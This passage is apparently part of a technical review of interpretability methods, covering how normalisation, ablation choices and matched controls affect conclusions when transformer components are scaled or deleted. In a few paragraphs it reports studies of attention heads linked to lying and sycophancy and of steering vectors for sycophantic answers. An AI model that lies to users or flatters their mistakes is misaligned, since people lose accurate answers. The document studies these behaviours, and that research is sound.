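The ratio S/S′ is the same quantity as k. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, measured from the average over all tokens, and a head contributes 1 of this. If ablating the head removes its contribution and shrinks the residual stream so that S/S′ = 1.05, the first term adds 0.5 and the second subtracts 1.05. The logit falls by 0.55 instead of 1, so the rescaling offsets nearly half of the drop. Even a ratio of 1.02 restores 0.2 of a 10-point logit gap between two tokens, which is noticeable when a direct effect above 1 is enough for a head to count as important.

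The stream usually does get shorter, because a head that strongly favours the right token tends to write in a direction that other components have also written in. Deleting it is like deleting the partly aligned vector at 60°. Rushing and Nanda tested this on a head in Pythia-160M that they chose because it showed the phenomenon well. They ran the model on a million tokens of the Pile, a large collection of text, and kept the 2% of tokens on which the head had its largest direct effect. The share of those tokens on which the ablation reduced the divisor depended on the replacement value:

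| Ablation | Tokens with a smaller divisor |
|---|---|
| Resample | 90.66% |
| Mean | 98.75% |
| Zero | 100% |

Zero ablation can reduce the residual stream's norm the most because it removes the head's output without replacing it. For one late head in Pythia-160M, it reduced the norm by about 5%. Zero-ablating another head in the model's last attention layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been supporting that token. No later component could have caused this, because Pythia-160M runs the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer in parallel and only the final normalisation follows them. For one head in GPT-2 Small, however, all three ablations changed the normalisation divisor by similar amounts.

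To estimate the overall size of the effect, Rushing and Nanda resample-ablated individual heads in several models, again keeping the top 2% of tokens for each head. They added up the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and feed-forward layers, and attributed the remaining self-repair to the final normalisation. This remainder averaged around 30% across many layers.

It is less clear what the 30% is a percentage of. The paper's introduction describes it as a share of self-repair, but the calculation divides by the head's direct effect. The ratio varied widely between tokens, so Rushing and Nanda clipped it to between 0% and 100% before averaging. They point out that, because of the clipping, the result could also mean that on 30% of tokens the normalisation effect is larger than the head's whole direct effect. They treat the figure as a sign that the effect exists and matters,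 not as a precise measurement.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found a much smaller figure in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. Their models judged statements true or false, and one or two neurons in each model accounted for more than half of the verdict. They moved those neurons' activations towards the values they take on a matching statement of the opposite kind, and in some runs up to four times as far. They measured how this changed the contributions of later units. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, one unit's contribution to the correct verdict on true statements rose from −2.86 in the normal run to +4.08 after the largest change, a shift of 6.94.

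Normalisation can only multiply a unit's contribution by a positive factor k, so it cannot change the contribution's sign, and the most it can add to the shift is (k − 1) times the original contribution. Ahmad and colleagues examined one unit in detail in each of three models. The Qwen unit had the largest share, with a k of 0.89, which gives a magnitude of 0.11 × 2.86, or about 0.31. This is 4.5% of the shift. At the ordinary strength of the intervention, the largest share was 0.6%. In half of the cases, normalisation would have moved the contribution in the wrong direction.

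This doesn't refute the 30%, because the two studies changed the model in different ways and measured different things. Rushing and Nanda replaced a head's output with something unrelated, which usually shortens the stream, while Ahmad and colleagues replaced a signal with its opposite. The formula for ‖r + αc‖² shows that a small change against the prevailing direction shortens the stream, but as the change grows, the squared term dominates and the stream becomes longer. On true statements in Gemma and Qwen, this had already begun to happen at the ordinary strength. Ahmad and colleagues accept that normalisation is a cause of self-repair under deletion and say that deletion experiments still need to control for it.

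The difference in measurement probably matters just as much. The first term in Rushing and Nanda's formula multiplies the whole logit, to which every component contributes, whereas the 4.5% figure is about one unit's contribution. Suppose the correct answer leads by 10, a later unit accounts for −0.1 of that lead, and an ablation makes k equal to 1.05. Normalisation then adds 0.5 to the lead but changes the unit's contribution by only 0.005. It could explain much of the surviving behaviour and almost none of the change in any particular unit. The low figure is therefore little reassurance to a researcher who scales a component and watches the model's answer, because the answer depends on the whole logit.

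A third study supports the idea that normalisation does not create the response of individual components. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for backup heads in GPT-2 Small. These heads take over when the model loses the heads that normally complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". They ranked heads by how much more damaging their deletion became once the main heads were gone, and the ranking placed a known backup head above another head 94.1% of the time. Holding the normalisation divisors fixed made the backup heads stand out more clearly, whereas it should have spoiled the ranking if the resizing of the stream had produced this pattern. The change in norm had added noise that partly hid the backup heads.

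### Models without normalisation

Removing normalisation is a more direct way to see what it contributes. Baroni and colleagues did this with all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced the divisor in one normalisation layer with a fixed average, trained the model a little further to let it adapt, and repeated this layer by layer until no divisor depended on the input. On a filtered version of the Pile, the loss ended up only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best comparison model. They also gave ordinary GPT-2 models the same amount of extra training, to separate its effects from those of removing normalisation.

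In the resulting models, which have no normalisation, subtracting a head's output from the stream after the last layer removes exactly the head's direct contribution from each logit and leaves the other contributions unchanged. Baroni and colleagues compared each head's direct logit attribution in GPT-2 Small with the effect of subtracting the head's output from the final stream and recomputing the normalisation. The two differed by an average of 49% of the effect's size in the original model and 58% in the model with ordinary extra training. They agreed exactly in the model without normalisation.

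The 49% is probably not a fair estimate of the error in a typical scaling experiment. Baroni and colleagues measured the logit of the correct token. Changing k also multiplies any part of that logit that all tokens share, and the shared part has no effect on the probabilities. A logit difference leaves out the shared part, so its error could be smaller. Rushing and Nanda avoided this problem by measuring every logit relative to the average.

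The confidence neurons give the clearest before-and-after comparison. In the original GPT-2 Medium, replacing the activations of the top three with their averages lowered the entropy of the model's predictions (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) by more than 3%, while the loss changed by only 0.1%. In the model without normalisation, neither changed. The neurons still had the same large weights in directions that the unembedding matrix nearly ignores, but increasing the norm of the residual stream no longer had any effect. For GPT-2 XL, the largest model, the paper reports that removing these neurons had the opposite effect, but it describes that effect as a rise in confidence, which also means lower entropy, so the direction of the change is unclear.

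Without normalisation, the models were also overconfident. Average entropy in GPT-2 Medium fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Losing the confidence neurons doesn't seem to explain all of the change. When Baroni and colleagues disabled the top three neurons in a GPT-2 Small given ordinary extra training, its entropy matched that of the model without normalisation, but their losses still differed by 0.06. GPT-2 XL failed more extremely. Its average loss on the unfiltered Pile was 130, compared with 2.4 for the original model, because it was wildly overconfident on a very small number of texts. In the original model, normalisation fixes the length of the vector that is multiplied by the unembedding matrix, which limits how large the logits can become.

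Even in a model without normalisation, the effect of scaling a component in an early layer may not be proportional to the factor, because the softmax in attention and the nonlinear functions in feed-forward layers remain. Baroni and colleagues also tested attribution patching, which uses gradients to predict the effect of replacing an activation with one from another prompt. Many researchers had blamed normalisation for the method's errors, but across 480 prompts it was no more accurate in the model without normalisation.

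All of these models were trained with normalisation and had it removed afterwards. In *Sparsity Moves Computation*, Smithline and Mascioli (2026) trained small one-layer transformers with and without RMSNorm from the start. One task was to add 7 to a three-digit number. In models without normalisation, deleting the feed-forward output left 11.9% of the answer's digits correct when the feed-forward layer was ordinary and 44.3% when it was a mixture of experts. Smithline and Mascioli take this to mean that attention learns to do more of the computation when each token has access to less of the feed-forward layer. Models trained with RMSNorm showed the same pattern, with smaller differences between the designs.

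The rescaling of the stream after deletion is unlikely to explain the smaller differences. In a one-layer model, only the final normalisation can follow the feed-forward layer, and changing its divisor multiplies all the logits by the same positive number. This doesn't affect accuracy, which depends only on which digit has the highest logit. More likely, the models trained with RMSNorm had learned to split the computation between attention and the feed-forward layer somewhat differently. Freezing the divisor during a deletion would remove the rescaling, but it would not show what the same model would have learned without normalisation.

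## Controls that separate size from content

Researchers use several controls to tell the effect of a component's content from the effect of resizing everything else. Each one rules out some explanations while leaving others open:

| Control | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the stream's original length after scaling | Later outputs count for more or less because the stream's length changed | The other contributions are still weaker or stronger relative to the scaled one |
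| Freeze the normalisation divisors | Normalisation resized everything else | Later components receive inputs of an abnormal length |
| Add a random vector as long as the change | Any change of that length would have the same effect | The random vector is unlike anything the model normally writes |
| Scale random heads, or heads from the same layer | Any head, or any head at that depth, would do | The chosen heads write larger outputs, or every task needs them |
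| Match the disruption of unrelated text | The intervention is simply more damaging | The damage happens to fall on this kind of prompt |
| Test an unrelated task | The model has become worse at everything | The intervention harms tasks that nobody tested |

### Restoring the original length

The obvious way to correct for a change in norm is to rescale the whole stream to its original length. In the earlier example, a component's output c has length 5, the rest of the stream r has length 10, and the two are perpendicular. Doubling c lengthens the stream from 11.18 to 14.14, and multiplying the whole stream by 0.79 brings it back to 11.18.

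In a model that normalises each component's input, restoring the norm makes no difference to the next component, which receives the same normalised vector either way, with r still 21% weaker than usual. The correction only affects how the stream combines with the outputs that later layers add. Without it, those outputs join a stream that is too long. Restoring the norm corrects their size relative to the whole stream, but it shortens r from 10 to 7.9, so they are larger relative to r than they normally would be. If no layer adds anything after the scaled component, the correction has no effect on the logits.

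Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured how much this distortion can matter. They studied steering, which adds a chosen vector to the stream, whereas scaling multiplies a component's own output and so adds a different vector on every prompt. Their results are therefore only a rough guide to scaling. They replaced the stream x with

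y = β‖x‖(γs + √(1 − γ²) v)

where s is a unit vector for a concept such as positive sentiment, and v is the unit vector for the part of x perpendicular to s. The number γ sets how closely the result points towards the concept, and β sets its length, with β = 1 restoring the original length. They tested seven models on four datasets and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts ordinary text less well. The table gives perplexity as a multiple of the unsteered model's:

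| γ | β = 0.9 | β = 1 | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 |

The vector's length hardly matters when steering is mild. Under strong steering, restoring the original length gives 1.8 times the perplexity of making the vector 20% longer, while the score on the target behaviour differs by less than 1.5 percentage points. A researcher who restored the length and then saw the model break down could attribute all the damage to the concept, when restoring the length caused some of it.

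Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a fixed length leaves too little room for other information. At γ = 0.7, a stream that started perpendicular to s keeps only 71% of its other content, whereas plain addition keeps all of it and makes the stream 40% longer. But the next layer in these models normalises its input, so it uses the same vector whatever β is. The difference must come from the balance between the steered stream and later outputs. A larger β probably helps because it reduces the relative weight of later layers whose inputs the steering has disturbed.

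They also trained probes to detect each concept from the stream's direction alone or its length alone. For truthfulness in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the direction probe was 81.1% accurate and the length probe 53.8%, close to chance. The length evidently holds little information about the concept, but changing it can still alter the model's confidence.

Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, restored the norm of weight matrices instead of activations. They used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into separate directions, each with its own strength, and scaled the strongest 1% of directions in the query and key matrices of nine layers of Llama-3.1-8B. These directions, about two per head, hold more than a third of the matrices' total squared norm. Accuracy on GSM8K was 57.8% without scaling and fell to 53.9%, 46.8%,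 38.6% and 32.7% at factors of 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.

This graded effect could still come from size, because a smaller factor also shrinks the matrices, which tends to shrink the attention scores. Shihab and colleagues therefore deleted the directions and then rescaled each matrix to its original norm. Accuracy was 31.9%, almost the same as the 32.7% without rescaling, so the smaller norm alone doesn't explain the loss.

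The correction also multiplied every remaining direction by about 1.24. Scaling both queries and keys this way makes the remaining part of the attention scores about 1.5 times as large, which sharpens attention. For this reason, Shihab and colleagues treat deletion without the correction as their main result. The correction could make a harmless deletion look helpful. Removing the weakest half of the directions left accuracy at 57.9%, and restoring the norm raised it to 58.5%. That gain is within the noise, and any real part of it would come from the rescaling, not the deletion. The main result is more secure because the damage was about the same whether or not the remaining directions were amplified.

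### Freezing the normalisation divisors

A more precise control is to record every normalisation divisor in the normal run and reuse them when scaling the component. Doubling c then doubles its contribution to the next component's input and leaves r's contribution unchanged. According to *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024), interpretability researchers often use frozen divisors as an approximation because they make normalisation linear.

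Freezing can also measure how much normalisation contributes. Rushing and Nanda ablated a head while holding the outputs of all later components fixed, once with the normalisation divisor free to change and once with it fixed too. Any difference between the two runs comes from normalisation alone, and this effect recovered a significant part of the logit difference.

Gong and colleagues let later components respond. Freezing the normalisation divisors raised how often their ranking placed a known backup head above another head from 94.1% to 98.3%. With the divisors frozen, the backup heads kept 81% of the extra importance they gained when the main heads were removed, so normalisation accounted for about a fifth of that gain and the rest was a response to the missing content.

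Freezing the divisors causes problems at large scaling factors. With c multiplied by 10 in the example above, the stream is 4.6 times its normal length, and the next component's input would be too. If this happened at every position, a head's attention scores could grow about twentyfold. Ordinary normalisation prevents such inputs, so the model has never received them. Freezing therefore works best for factors near 1. It also removes any real function that a component performs through the norm, as the confidence neurons do, so results are worth reporting both with and without freezing.

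### Random directions of equal length

Scaling a component's output c by a factor α adds (α − 1)c to the residual stream. A common control adds a random vector of the same length, |α − 1|‖c‖, at the same position. If the behaviour changes just as much, the content of c probably doesn't matter.

But two changes of equal length can affect the stream's length differently. In the earlier case with c and r 60° apart, deleting c shortens the stream from 13.23 to 10, so normalisation strengthens everything else by 32%. The control adds a random vector of the same length as c, which is 5. This vector is almost perpendicular to the stream, so adding it lengthens the stream to 14.14, and normalisation weakens everything else by 6%.

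One can match both. Split (α − 1)c into a part along the stream and a part perpendicular to it, keep the first, and replace the second with a random perpendicular vector of the same length. The new stream then has exactly the same length as the scaled one, so the next normalisation layer resizes the existing contributions equally in both runs. (In a model with LayerNorm, this calculation applies to the centred vectors.)

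A random direction can also be a poor control if every direction is equally likely, because the vector may be unlike anything the model produces. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) raises this concern about attempts to suppress personal information in a model's output. Such a vector might disrupt predictions for reasons unrelated to personal information, making the chosen direction look weak by comparison. The paper instead takes its control directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions called features. For each chosen feature, the control substitutes the directions of 20 other features from the same autoencoder and keeps the positions and lengths the same.

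*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) builds its comparison directions by mixing real activations other than the current one. It warns against using the direction from the current activation to another one, because moving that way also removes part of the current activation.

Random directions may also disrupt the model too little to be a fair control. Aparin and Gaintseva held the residual stream's length and concept score fixed and rotated the rest of the vector by 0.2 radians. Rotating towards random directions raised perplexity by 15% to 21%, while rotating towards directions in which activations vary a lot raised it by 32% to 43%. These averages come from only two cases for each kind of direction, but they suggest that a component can have a larger effect than a random vector simply because it writes in a direction the model uses heavily. For a scaling experiment, another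 head's output rescaled to the same length is probably a fairer control.

Shihab and colleagues compared several such controls on the query and key matrices, using Llama-3.1-8B's average score over five reasoning tasks:

| Change to the matrices | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Delete the strongest directions | 22.8 |
| Subtract random directions with the same strengths | 3.1 |
| Disturb other directions, matching activation size and logit variance | 3.5 |
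| Delete the strongest directions and add random ones of the same strengths | 7.0 |
| Delete the same number of the weakest directions | 0.6 |

The second and third rows show that a disturbance of the same size does little harm elsewhere in the matrices. The pattern held beyond Llama. In all 20 combinations of four models and five tasks, deleting the strongest directions did more damage than the average of five random controls, and 18 of the differences were statistically significant.

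The fourth row is harder to explain. This change did more damage than the random controls, which Shihab and colleagues take as evidence that the learned directions matter. But it removes the same directions as the first row, where random replacements prevented over two-thirds of the damage. If the model had lost essential content, random directions should not have restored it. Part of the damage may therefore come from missing size, although amplifying the remaining directions did not help on GSM8K. The controls rule out a simple explanation based on size, but they don't fully support one based on content.

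### Random heads and heads from the same layer

Huang tested whether the heads that look most important for a task matter more than other heads. In the target task, each prompt contained four random words followed by the first three again, and GPT-2 Small had to copy the fourth. Huang used half of the 200 prompts to choose heads and the other half to test them. An unrelated task, adding two numbers from 1 to 20, served as a comparison.

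Huang measured all 144 heads with the correct hook and with the misplaced one described earlier, which zeroes a slice of the attention layer's finished output instead of one head's values. The two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.057 and shared none of their top five heads. Comparing heads with matched controls would not reveal this mistake, because the same hook would corrupt the controls as well.

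GPT-2 Small got 99.5% of the copying prompts right and none of the addition prompts. Because accuracy on addition can't fall any further (a floor effect), a researcher might wrongly conclude that deleting a head leaves arithmetic intact. On copying, where accuracy is near the ceiling, a head can matter without changing the answer. The model's average log-probability for the correct word on that task was −0.83, which corresponds to a probability of about 44%. An ablation could halve that probability and still leave the correct word as the most likely one. Huang therefore used log-probability, which can change in both cases.

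Log-probability can mislead a test of size against content, because it also changes when a component only alters the model's confidence through the final normalisation. Reporting accuracy as well, or measuring log-probability with the divisor in that normalisation held fixed, helps identify these changes in confidence.

With the correct hook, the five heads with the largest effects were three in layer 0, one in layer 1 and one in layer 11. On the held-out prompts, deleting one of them lowered the log-probability of the correct word by an average of 0.412, equivalent to multiplying its probability by 0.66. Huang compared this average with 1,000 random sets of five heads and 1,000 sets from the same layers as the chosen heads:

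| Heads deleted | Mean fall in log-probability | Middle 90% of draws |
|---|---|---|
| Five chosen heads | 0.412 | – |
| Random heads | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

None of the 2,000 control sets matched the effect of the five chosen heads. The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same on both halves of the prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.974. So neither chance in selecting the heads nor their depth explains the effect. But Huang averaged the effects of deleting heads one at a time, so the experiment didn't measure the effect of deleting all five together.

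The evidence that the heads matter for copying in particular was weaker. Huang subtracted each head's effect on addition from its effect on copying. The difference averaged 0.139 for the chosen heads, and 7.8% of random sets had a difference at least as large. In a single repeat, planned in advance with 500 prompts per task, the difference fell to 0.056, and 27.4% of random sets matched or exceeded it. The heads clearly matter for copying, but they may matter about as much for other tasks. This would be unsurprising for heads in layer 0, which read only the embeddings and may prepare information that many later components use.

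Addition is a weak comparison because GPT-2 Small can't do it. The log-probability of an answer can still change, but the model never gives that answer. A task the model can perform would better test whether the heads support more than copying.

Huang then repeated the experiment on DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2. The misplaced hook again gave an unrelated ranking with no shared top-five heads, and the chosen heads again beat both controls. This time their effect was also specific to copying, with a difference of 0.492 that no random set matched. The model's copying accuracy was only 90%, so it was further from the ceiling. The same procedure therefore supported a claim of specificity in only one of the two models.

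Huang did not match the heads for the size of their outputs. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) shows why this can matter. It zeroed heads that it links to both lying and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistakes. It compared them with an equal number of random heads and with random heads whose output projections had the same norm. The table gives the change in the logit difference for four of the six models:

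| Model | Chosen heads | Same norm | Same number only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +3.91 | +0.61 | +0.22 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.45 | +0.31 | +0.01 |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.64 | −0.01 | −0.15 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | +8.47 | +2.98 | +0.73 |

In Mistral-7B, the chosen heads look 45 times as influential as ordinary random heads but only 1.5 times as influential as heads with the same output projection norm. The paper concludes that size does not drive the effect, which is convincing for Gemma and Qwen but much less so for Mistral. Matching on this norm is also imperfect, because a head with a small output projection can have large value vectors. Matching on the measured length of each head's output would be better.

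Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, removed autoencoder features that were active both when a model answered directly and when it reasoned first. To control for size, they compared removed vectors of similar lengths. Removing the shared features still lowered the probability of the model's answer much more than removing other features did, so the amount of activation removed explains little of the shared features' effect.

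### Matching the disruption

Vectors of equal length can disrupt a model to very different degrees, so matching their effect on unrelated text is a stronger control than matching their length. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) proposed this control for steering, and *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) used it alongside two simpler ones.

Raj made each steering vector by subtracting a model's average activation on answers that lack a behaviour, such as sycophancy, from its average on answers that show it. The study covered seven behaviours in four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Raj chose each vector's layer and strength on one set of data, fixed them, and only then ran the controls on the 109 resulting interventions. Each intervention faced 20 vectors of each kind:

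- Norm-matched vectors had random directions and the same length as the steering vector.
- Label-shuffled vectors came from the same pairs of answers, but with the two answers swapped at random in about half of the pairs.
- Disruption-matched vectors had random directions, with their strength adjusted until they changed the model's predictions on 48 prompts about the other behaviours by about as much as the steering vector did. Raj measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence and accepted differences of up to 10%.

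The real vectors moved the probability of the target answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points in the intended direction, while all three controls averaged less than half a point. But the real vector's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its label-shuffled controls in only 79 of the 109 cases, compared with 92 for its disruption-matched controls and 105 for its norm-matched controls.

Luo and colleagues offer a likely reason, which is that shuffled vectors often keep much of the steering vector's direction. Completely random directions are nearly perpendicular to it, so they are easy to beat. Suppose each pair of answers differs by a shared vector v plus some noise. Randomly swapping the answers within pairs cancels most of v, but also most of the noise. When the researcher rescales the result to the original length, the remainder of v can again make up a large part of the vector.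 This remainder points the right way in some draws and the wrong way in others, so the average effect is near zero even though single draws can have strong effects. A failure to beat shuffled vectors may therefore mean that the control contains some of the signal.

The equivalent disruption control for component scaling is to scale a comparison head until it changes the model's output on unrelated text as much as the chosen head does. If the chosen head still changes the target behaviour much more, general damage is a poor explanation. But the two heads are matched only on the kind of text used for the comparison. If that text is news articles, a head needed for all question answering could pass this test and still have no special role in recalling capitals.

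Choosing the unrelated tasks well is just as important. Raj limited each vector's strength so that it did at most 3 percentage points of harm on three benchmarks of knowledge and common sense. The vectors still lowered accuracy on GSM8K by an average of 10.2 points and raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 6.6%. The drop on GSM8K was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases, partly because the test had just 64 questions. The rise in perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the length of the added vector relative to the stream, which suggests that much of the harm depended on size.

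Shihab and colleagues found a similar limit when they deleted the strongest query and key directions. The damage extended beyond reasoning. The model lost 11.8 points on working out who or what a word refers to in a long text, compared with 3.5 on a test of following instructions and 1.9 on one of common sense. They concluded that the directions probably help the model track which value belongs to which name, in mathematics or elsewhere.

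For a more specific comparison, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, used a rival answer. They required a vector for Paris to raise Paris relative to Tokyo, a vector for Tokyo to do the reverse, and random vectors to do neither. A vector that only made the model less confident would fail the first two tests. They also set each vector's strength as a fraction of the stream's length. Without this step, the same coefficient gave vectors between 12% and 27% as long as the stream in different Qwen3 models, so differences between models could partly reflect differences in vector strength.

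### Testing the norm explanation directly

The controls so far hold size constant and check whether the effect survives. Another approach is to vary the suspected cause by itself. Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, did this for grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but only starts to answer new ones correctly much later. Networks with larger weights take longer to start answering new examples correctly, and researchers had suspected that the weight norm sets the delay.

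Truong trained small networks to add numbers modulo 59 or 97 and rescaled their weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen value. In the modulo 59 task, raising the norm by 15% increased the time to grok from 3,675 to 12,600 steps. But larger weights also produce larger logits, and so more extreme probabilities. To separate the effect of the norm from the effect of logit size, Truong divided the logits by a fixed number, called a temperature, before calculating the training loss. This changes the size of the logits but not the norm of the weights.

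When the temperature restored the logits to their usual size, the time fell to about 5,200 steps, although the weights were still 15% larger. This removed 83% of the added delay (89% for modulo 97), so most of the effect of the weight norm came from the size of the logits.

Truong also tested whether the temperature sped up all learning, and found that the time needed to fit the training examples stayed between 175 and 200 steps. To test whether the repeated rescaling caused the delay, Truong continued training from one saved state with the same rescaling at two different norms. The higher norm still took 3.4 times as long. With a squared-error loss, which ties the outputs to fixed targets, the temperature could hardly change the size of the logits. The norm still had an effect, but it was about half as large and must have worked in another way.

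These are tiny networks, and the outcome is training time, so the results don't show how scaling a head would affect a language model. But the same method can be used there. In the earlier example, doubling a component should have raised Warsaw's lead to 11, but the final normalisation multiplied the lead by 0.79, leaving 8.7. Dividing the logits by 0.79 restores the lead to 11. If a drop in confidence disappears after this correction, the final normalisation caused it. The correction doesn't undo the effects of earlier normalisation layers on the attention heads and feed-forward layers between the scaled component and the final normalisation.

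To separate the effects of size and content, one can record every normalisation divisor while the component is scaled, then run the model with those divisors and the component at its normal strength. This run includes the change in size but not the change in content. A second run isolates the change in content by scaling the component while holding the divisors at their values from the unmodified model. If only the first run changes the behaviour, resizing is enough to explain the result, and if only the second does, the component's content is enough. If both do, their effects need not add up to the full effect of scaling, because the attention and feed-forward layers respond nonlinearly to their inputs.

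## Graded factors, deletion and compensation

Most of the controls above test an intervention at one strength. Testing several strengths also shows how the effect changes with the scaling factor α. Deletion compares only α = 0 with α = 1, so it can't distinguish two components that have the same effect when deleted but behave differently at every factor in between.

### The shape of the curve

Suppose Warsaw leads London by 3 and one head contributes 4 to that lead, so the rest of the model slightly favours London. Counting only direct effects and ignoring all other tokens, scaling the head gives:

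| α | Warsaw's lead | Probability of Warsaw | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 27% | London |
| 0.5 | 1 | 73% | Warsaw |
| 1 | 3 | 95% | Warsaw |
| 1.5 | 5 | 99.3% | Warsaw |
| 2 | 7 | 99.9% | Warsaw |

The lead changes linearly with α, the probability levels off, and the answer switches abruptly at α = 0.25. The head's contribution is the same in all three columns, so the shape of a curve depends on the measure as well as the component. The logit difference is the best measure to start with. The effect of a small change can also be a poor predictor of the effect of deletion. Raising α from 0.9 to 1.1 increases the probability by 3.7 percentage points. At that rate, deletion would lower it by about 18 points, but the actual drop is 68 points.

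The common shapes each have more than one explanation:

| Shape | What it suggests | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | The behaviour responds in proportion to the component's output | Whether a matched control gives the same slope |
| Saturating | Something limits the response, such as normalisation or a probability close to 1 | The logits, with and without frozen divisors |
| Threshold | The measure counts whole answers, or other components cope until the signal is nearly gone | The logit difference at factors close to 0 |
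| U-shaped | Any change from normal strength disturbs the model, or two routes oppose each other | Unrelated text, and the same curve with one route held fixed |
| Flat | The behaviour doesn't depend on the component, or other effects cancel the change | Whether the hook worked, and each head separately |

A straight-line relationship between the scaling factor and the score is the easiest result to interpret, but it doesn't establish that the component controls the behavior, because general damage to the model can also grow steadily. Shihab and colleagues therefore needed matched controls even though their accuracy scores fell at every step. A U-shape, like the one in Park, Jeong and Kang's MATH scores, is more direct evidence against the component controlling the behavior.

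### Scaling around zero or around the mean

Multiplying a component's output also multiplies whatever it writes on every prompt. To leave that constant part alone, a researcher can scale only the difference between the output c and its average μ over similar prompts. The two interventions are:

Around zero: c becomes αc, so r′ = r + (α − 1)c

Around the mean: c becomes μ + α(c − μ), so r′ = r + (α − 1)(c − μ)

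At α = 0, scaling around zero is zero ablation and scaling around the mean μ is mean ablation. For any α, the two results differ by (α − 1)μ.

Suppose a head adds 6 to the logit of every city name on every question about capitals, and adds 1 more to Warsaw's on the Poland question. We can write its output on the Poland question as (6, 1). The preference for one city averages out over many countries, so its mean output is (6, 0).

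| α | Scaled around zero | Scaled around the mean |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | (−6, −1) | (6, −1) |
| 0 | (0, 0) | (6, 0) |
| 0.5 | (3, 0.5) | (6, 0.5) |
| 2 | (12, 2) | (6, 2) |

Both methods change the preference for Warsaw equally. Scaling around zero also changes the information that the answer is a city, and at α = −1 it pushes the model away from cities. If the two numbers are also lengths along perpendicular directions, doubling around zero lengthens the output from 6.1 to 12.2, but doubling around the mean only to 6.3. Scaling around the mean therefore usually disturbs the normalisation less than scaling around zero when a component has a large constant part.

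The choice between the two zero points can also change which head looks more important. Suppose a second head writes (0, 2), with a mean of (0, 0). Zero ablation lowers Warsaw's logit by 7 for the first head and 2 for the second, so the first looks more important. Mean ablation lowers it by 1 and 2, so the second does. By the logit difference between Warsaw and London, the second head matters more under both methods, because the difference cancels whatever a head adds equally to both logits.

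The zero point should therefore match the claim. Scaling around the head's mean over capital questions is the better test of whether the head determines which capital the model names. That mean is the wrong zero point for testing whether the head makes the model name a city at all, because it already contains the information that the answer is a city. Scaling the head to zero around its mean over ordinary web text would remove most of that information.

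### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose choosing the replacement value by its effect on the model. They distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. It deletes information about the prompt, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure, but it may also "spoof" later components by giving them false information. Replacing a head's output on a question about Poland with its output on a question about France does both, because it removes information about Poland and inserts information about France. A vector of zeros can also mislead later components.

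Optimal ablation sets the component to the single constant that does the least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(model with the component set to a, normal model)

Here L is a loss that measures how far the altered model's predictions are from the normal model's. There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. Resample ablation uses many values chosen without regard to the prompt, so its average harm can't be lower than that of a*. Zero and mean ablation each use one constant, so they can't do less harm than a*, the best constant. Since a* also carries no information about the individual prompt, any harm they cause beyond that of a* must come from the replacement value.

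One test covered every attention head and feed-forward layer in GPT-2 Small, using sentences that the model must complete with the right name. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much harm as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resample ablation. Most of the harm that the usual methods measure on this task therefore comes from spoofing, where the replacement value misleads later layers, rather than from the loss of the component's information.

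The methods also ranked the components differently. As a reference, Li and Janson replaced each component's output with the value it takes when only the names in the sentence are changed. The rank correlation with this reference was 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.907 for optimal ablation.

The constant in optimal ablation is fitted to one task, so it can carry information about that task, such as the fact that the next word is a name. Like mean ablation, the method therefore measures the part of a component's contribution that varies between prompts and misses any part that is the same every time. It also gives a minimum effect rather than a typical one. In a graded experiment, the fitted constant a* could replace μ in the formula for scaling around the mean.

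### Self-repair since the Hydra effect

Later layers can still respond to a replacement value, however good it is. McGrath and colleagues named this response the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. They recorded every layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top-ranked token, then resample-ablated one attention layer and recorded the contributions again.

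In the examples shown, one later attention layer contributed much more after an ablation, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Ablating layer 18, for instance, increased the contribution of layer 20. The late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the favoured token's logit, lowered it less. The model had been trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and would have been an obvious reason for the model to learn backups. These changes only partly compensated for the ablations, which on average still lowered the favoured token's logit.

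These results have two possible explanations. A later component could switch on in response to the loss, or it could respond to the earlier signal all the time, so that removing the signal changes its output without any backup mechanism. Suppose an attention layer adds 4 to Warsaw's lead and a later feed-forward layer always subtracts a quarter of whatever the attention layer adds. Deleting the attention layer then lowers the lead by 3 instead of 4, which looks like repair even though no component has taken over.

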